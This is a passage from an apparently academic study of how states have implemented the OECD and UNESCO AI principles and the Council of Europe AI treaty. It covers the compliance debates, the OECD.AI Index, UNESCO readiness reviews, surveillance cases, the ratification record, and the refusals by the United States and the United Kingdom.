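A different objection concerns an agreement's depth, meaning how much it requires states to change what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally keep to their treaties, even with little enforcement. They argued that states often comply because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Since governments choose their own commitments, a high rate of compliance does not show that an agreement changed anything.

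This fits the Council of Europe treaty better than the UNESCO text. A state with strong existing laws could ratify the treaty while changing fairly little, but a government that practises mass surveillance would have to change a great deal to comply with UNESCO's ban on it. UNESCO's members kept many demands above what they were already doing and made them voluntary. The likely result is patchy compliance rather than the easy compliance that worried Downs and colleagues.

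Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offered an explanation for this choice in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They described international commitments along three dimensions: how far they bind, how precise they are, and how much power they give a third party to interpret or enforce them. States can soften a commitment by relaxing any of the three. Softer law is quicker to negotiate, requires governments to give up less sovereignty, and lets them learn about an uncertain subject before they commit.

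The changes to the UNESCO draft closely match Abbott and Snidal's account. States weakened the obligation by adding "voluntary" and replacing "must" with "should". They limited UNESCO's role by dropping the comparative index and confining its help to interested states. They gave up much less precision, and in places added some. Their account explains why governments with such different views could accept a detailed text, but it does not show that those governments understood the details the same way.

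### One word in three capitals

The heading of the first OECD principle includes "inclusive" and "sustainable development", and inclusiveness is one of UNESCO's four values. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the EU and more than 60 countries, including China, India and Brazil, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. Natorski attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", although the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

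Chinese documents treat inclusion largely as a matter between countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for a "people-centred" approach, but as Natorski notes, it also stresses national sovereignty and the equality of all countries in developing and governing AI. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 also proposes helping developing countries get access to AI. The 2023 document opposes bias based on ethnicity, belief or gender too, so Chinese and Western texts differ in emphasis.

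In EU law, inclusion is mainly about individuals and groups. The AI Act began to apply in stages in February 2025. Its preamble links fairness to involving diverse people in AI development and to promoting equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity.

The US government has moved away from that meaning. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for the national standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risks. Fourteen months earlier, under the previous president, the United States had joined other OECD countries in adding references to misinformation and environmental sustainability to the OECD principles.

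Stix and Maas warned that an incompletely theorised agreement can be brittle, because nobody has worked out in advance where it will break down. The American refusal in Paris may be an example, though the new administration's dislike of AI regulation may explain it as much as the word "inclusive" does. The United States still adheres to the OECD Recommendation, whose first principle still has "inclusive growth" in its heading.

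## What have states done since?

Since accepting these texts, governments have written AI strategies, passed laws and filed many reports. Much of this is consistent with the principles. But governments had other reasons to act on AI, and the official reviews mostly count activity without establishing what prompted it.

### The OECD's count of policies

In April 2024 the OECD reported to ministers on how adherents had carried out its Recommendation. The report relied mainly on a survey in which governments describe their own policies. Twice a year the OECD invites a contact point in each jurisdiction to fill in a standard form, covering details such as budget and target group, and adds the answers to a public database. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from adherents and the EU. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy and three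 more were preparing one.

The OECD took this "wealth of policy initiatives" as a sign of adherents' commitment to the Principles, but some of the policies are older than the Principles. Canada's national AI strategy, one of the review's examples for the recommendation on skills, dates from 2017. France and Germany had also published strategies before the Principles were adopted in May 2019.

Governments that had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation were also making AI policy. Emily Tyler's *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, which records the database as of August 2022, includes China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. By January 2024, non-adhering jurisdictions had reported 170 initiatives, about seven each, compared with about 18 for each adherent. The Principles may explain part of that gap, but adherents are also richer on average, and their officials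 are more used to answering OECD surveys.

National AI strategies have kept spreading among countries with little connection to the OECD. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, more than half of newly adopted strategies came from developing countries that had not had one before. The report identifies "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's control over its own AI, as the idea common to recent national efforts. This motive for writing a strategy does not come from the OECD.

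A count also gives every policy the same weight. The review cites both Korea's AI ethics textbooks for schools and the EU's AI Act as examples of progress, but only the AI Act can lead to a fine.

The OECD sent delegates a separate questionnaire in December 2023, and the answers were franker. Some adherents said their main difficulty was turning such broad principles into practical measures. Several thought the Principles would not be enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation. But at least some of the questions got few answers. Of the 46 adherents, 17 chose the main opportunities of generative AI from a list, and only seven chose the main risks.

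The review also describes arrangements for monitoring and evaluating national strategies as "still rare", with Canada as an exception, so most governments could not have shown that their strategies worked. Efforts to track AI's effects on jobs and help workers through the change "appear limited to date", although the OECD's wording for governments is firmest on jobs.

The review prominently cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as progress on both regulation and jobs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration issued another that month, which Stanford HAI says was meant to strengthen American dominance in AI and remove regulatory barriers. The United States remained an adherent throughout. A government can evidently reverse a policy that the OECD counted as implementation without having to leave the Recommendation or explain itself to the other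 adherents.

### The definition that reached the statute book

The OECD's definition of an AI system provides much better evidence of influence. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it defined AI partly by a list of techniques, including machine learning and statistical methods. Legislators dropped the list, and the final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. This is almost exactly the OECD's wording, and the Council of Europe treaty uses nearly the same definition.

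The EU's AI Act is stronger evidence than the count of initiatives because we can compare the final law with an earlier draft. The EU replaced the draft's definition of AI with one very close to the OECD's. The EU and the OECD probably influenced each other, since the OECD revised its definition in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators settled the Act, and many EU governments sit on the OECD's committees.

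The definition determines which products the law covers. It leaves open what anyone must do with those products, which is where governments disagree most. The review lists other borrowings, mostly in guidance. For example, Denmark and Ireland used the Principles in guidelines for their public sectors, and Mexico drew on them for recommendations about personal data.

### What the OECD.AI Index measures

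In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published *The OECD.AI Index*, a more systematic attempt to measure implementation. It combines 28 indicators for OECD member countries. The OECD makes the data comparable, estimates missing values, puts the indicators on a common scale, weights them and adds them up. The results for 2023 and 2024, as summarised by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts (2026), differ widely between countries and between parts of the index.

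Those differences are hard to interpret as differences in commitment. The index covers only the OECD's five recommendations to governments and leaves out the five principles, such as transparency and accountability. A country with generous research funding and plenty of engineers could therefore score well even if its tax office refused to explain any of the decisions it made using AI. The OECD presents the index as a measure of both "national AI capabilities" and progress on the Recommendation, but a rich country can have strong capabilities without having done much to implement the Recommendation.

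The index still improves on counting initiatives, because it compares countries on the same indicators and governments can't raise their scores just by reporting more policies. If the OECD repeats it for long enough, it could show whether countries' scores change after they adhere to the principles. The OECD plans to extend the index to all members of the Global Partnership on AI, which would allow more comparisons.

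The OECD has also responded to the complaint that its principles are too broad to apply. Ministers asked for practical guidance when they revised the Principles in 2024, and in January 2026 the OECD approved due diligence guidance for responsible AI, to help companies find and deal with the harm their AI systems might do. The guidance is voluntary and is again mainly for companies rather than governments.

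### UNESCO's readiness reviews

UNESCO's main tool for putting its Recommendation into practice is the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a review of how prepared a country is to apply the text. Once a government agrees to take part, a national team answers a questionnaire about the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. The team also consults officials, companies, researchers and civil society, and the process ends in a report with recommendations. UNESCO does not use the results to rank countries, as governments insisted in 2021.

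More than 70 countries, over a third of UNESCO's members, had taken part in the reviews by June 2025. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a comparison of AI policies in 80 countries, treats this as a sign of progress on the Recommendation. It is at least a sign of interest, because governments choose to take part and let outsiders comment on their laws. But a review requires little from a government and brings it expert advice, and the government can ignore the review's recommendations.

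Chile completed one of the first reviews, in 2023. The report recommended updating the country's rules on personal data, which rested mainly on a 1999 law. In May 2024 the government published a revised AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, and UNESCO credited its own recommendations for both. Chile also enacted a new data protection law that December, but the bill had been before Congress since 2017. The review probably shaped the AI policy and at most added some pressure for the data law.

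India's report followed in February 2026. It is a small piece of evidence that India takes the Recommendation seriously, of a kind that the record of the 2021 negotiations could not provide.

Formal reports from governments would allow a broader comparison. UNESCO's constitution obliges members to report, normally every four years, on what they have done about its recommendations. Seventy-seven countries, about 40 per cent of the membership, reported on the Recommendation on Open Science, which covers a less contentious subject and was adopted at the same session as the AI text. It is unclear how many have reported on the AI recommendation, so the main public evidence is still the readiness reports, which cover only governments that volunteered.

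### Testing the ban on social scoring and mass surveillance

Although UNESCO doesn't define social scoring or mass surveillance, its ban on them is a good test of how states behave, because some governments would have to give something up to follow it.

China's social credit system, the usual example of social scoring, only partly fits that description. It has no single national score for each citizen, and much of it consists of records and blacklists that courts and regulators keep. People who ignore a court judgment, for instance, can be barred from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. This can be harsh, but it hardly requires AI. Some cities have experimented with awarding and deducting points for residents' behaviour, which is closer to what UNESCO's text rules out. In March 2025 the Chinese leadership issued 23 measures to develop the system further.

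The evidence on surveillance is clearer. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iranian authorities were using drones and facial recognition to enforce the compulsory headscarf. Neither government had blocked UNESCO's text. Any reasonable definition of mass surveillance would probably include scanning crowds for dissidents or for women with uncovered hair.

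Democracies also scan crowds, though usually for narrower purposes and under more legal control. Police in England and Wales scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024, according to the Guardian and Liberty Investigates. The police compare each face with a list of wanted people and delete the data if there is no match. The British government therefore regards the practice as targeted, while campaigners call it mass surveillance because the cameras scan everyone who walks past. UNESCO's text can't settle the argument. The government opened a consultation on a specific legal framework for the technology in December 2025, four years after accepting the Recommendation and well after police began using live facial recognition.

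The EU has gone furthest in turning these ideas into law. Its AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. The Act defines this as rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, when the rating leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that happens in an unrelated context. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act contains no general ban on mass surveillance. It bars the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack, and it does not apply to national security.

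Even there, practice has been uneven. In March 2025, a month after the bans took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at prohibited events, including Pride marches.

The EU's ban on social scoring is also poor evidence of UNESCO's influence. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation. UNESCO's draft of September 2020 contained no such ban, so the EU could have influenced UNESCO instead. There is no obvious case of a government ending a surveillance programme because of the Recommendation.

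### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe treaty is a simpler test because each ratification is public and dated. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories. Ten signed on the first day, one later in 2024, seven in 2025 and three in 2026. The latest was Albania in June, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

The EU's ratification of 15 May 2026 still appears to be the only one. The European Parliament had approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty requires five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Because that ratification also covers the EU's own countries, the three will probably have to come from the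 15 members outside the EU that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

After the fifth ratification, three months must pass before the treaty enters into force on the first day of the next month. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not bind anyone until 1 April 2027.

This pace isn't unusual for a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which had the same threshold for entering into force, opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004. The AI treaty would have taken about as long if it took effect in April 2027. However, two years and three months after opening, it has one ratification, while the cybercrime convention had four by that stage.

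Some governments may be slow to ratify because they take the treaty's duties seriously. Switzerland announced in February 2025 that it intended to ratify, and gave officials until the end of 2026 to prepare the necessary changes to Swiss law for consultation. It could have moved faster if it had expected the treaty to change nothing. For most signatories, however, there is little public evidence of whether the delay reflects careful preparation or lack of interest.

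### Who has refused, and what they rejected

In July 2025, the State Department announced that the United States would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. It accused the organisation of promoting divisive social and cultural causes and of focusing too much on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which it called a globalist agenda. It also objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member. It did not mention the AI Recommendation.

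The decision was therefore mainly a rejection of the institution. However, the Recommendation also supports the Sustainable Development Goals and has a whole policy area on gender. The administration opposes much of this agenda in its own policies and would probably object to these parts of the text wherever they appeared. It has less obvious reason to object to the principles on safety or privacy, which largely match those in the OECD text it still accepts.

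The refusals at the G20 in November 2025 had even less to do with AI. President Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit over South Africa's alleged mistreatment of its white minority. Argentina attended but declined to endorse the declaration, mainly because of its language on the Middle East. The declaration therefore reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles without the support of two governments that adhere to the OECD version. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and is due to host the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Whether the Miami declaration mentions the Principles will be better evidence of the American position on them than the boycott was.

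Paris is a harder case, because there the United States and the United Kingdom objected to a statement on AI itself. Vice-President Vance warned in his speech at the February 2025 summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That is a substantive objection, but it is largely compatible with the OECD Principles, which require very little regulation. Britain's stated complaints were instead about governance and national security. These are more likely to have been its main problem than the word "sustainable", because it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit the same day.

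Both countries joined the next statement, a declaration on AI built around voluntary initiatives. More than 80 countries endorsed it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Ministers from the Global Partnership on AI also met there, and the OECD (2026) described their talks as "grounded in the OECD Recommendation on AI".
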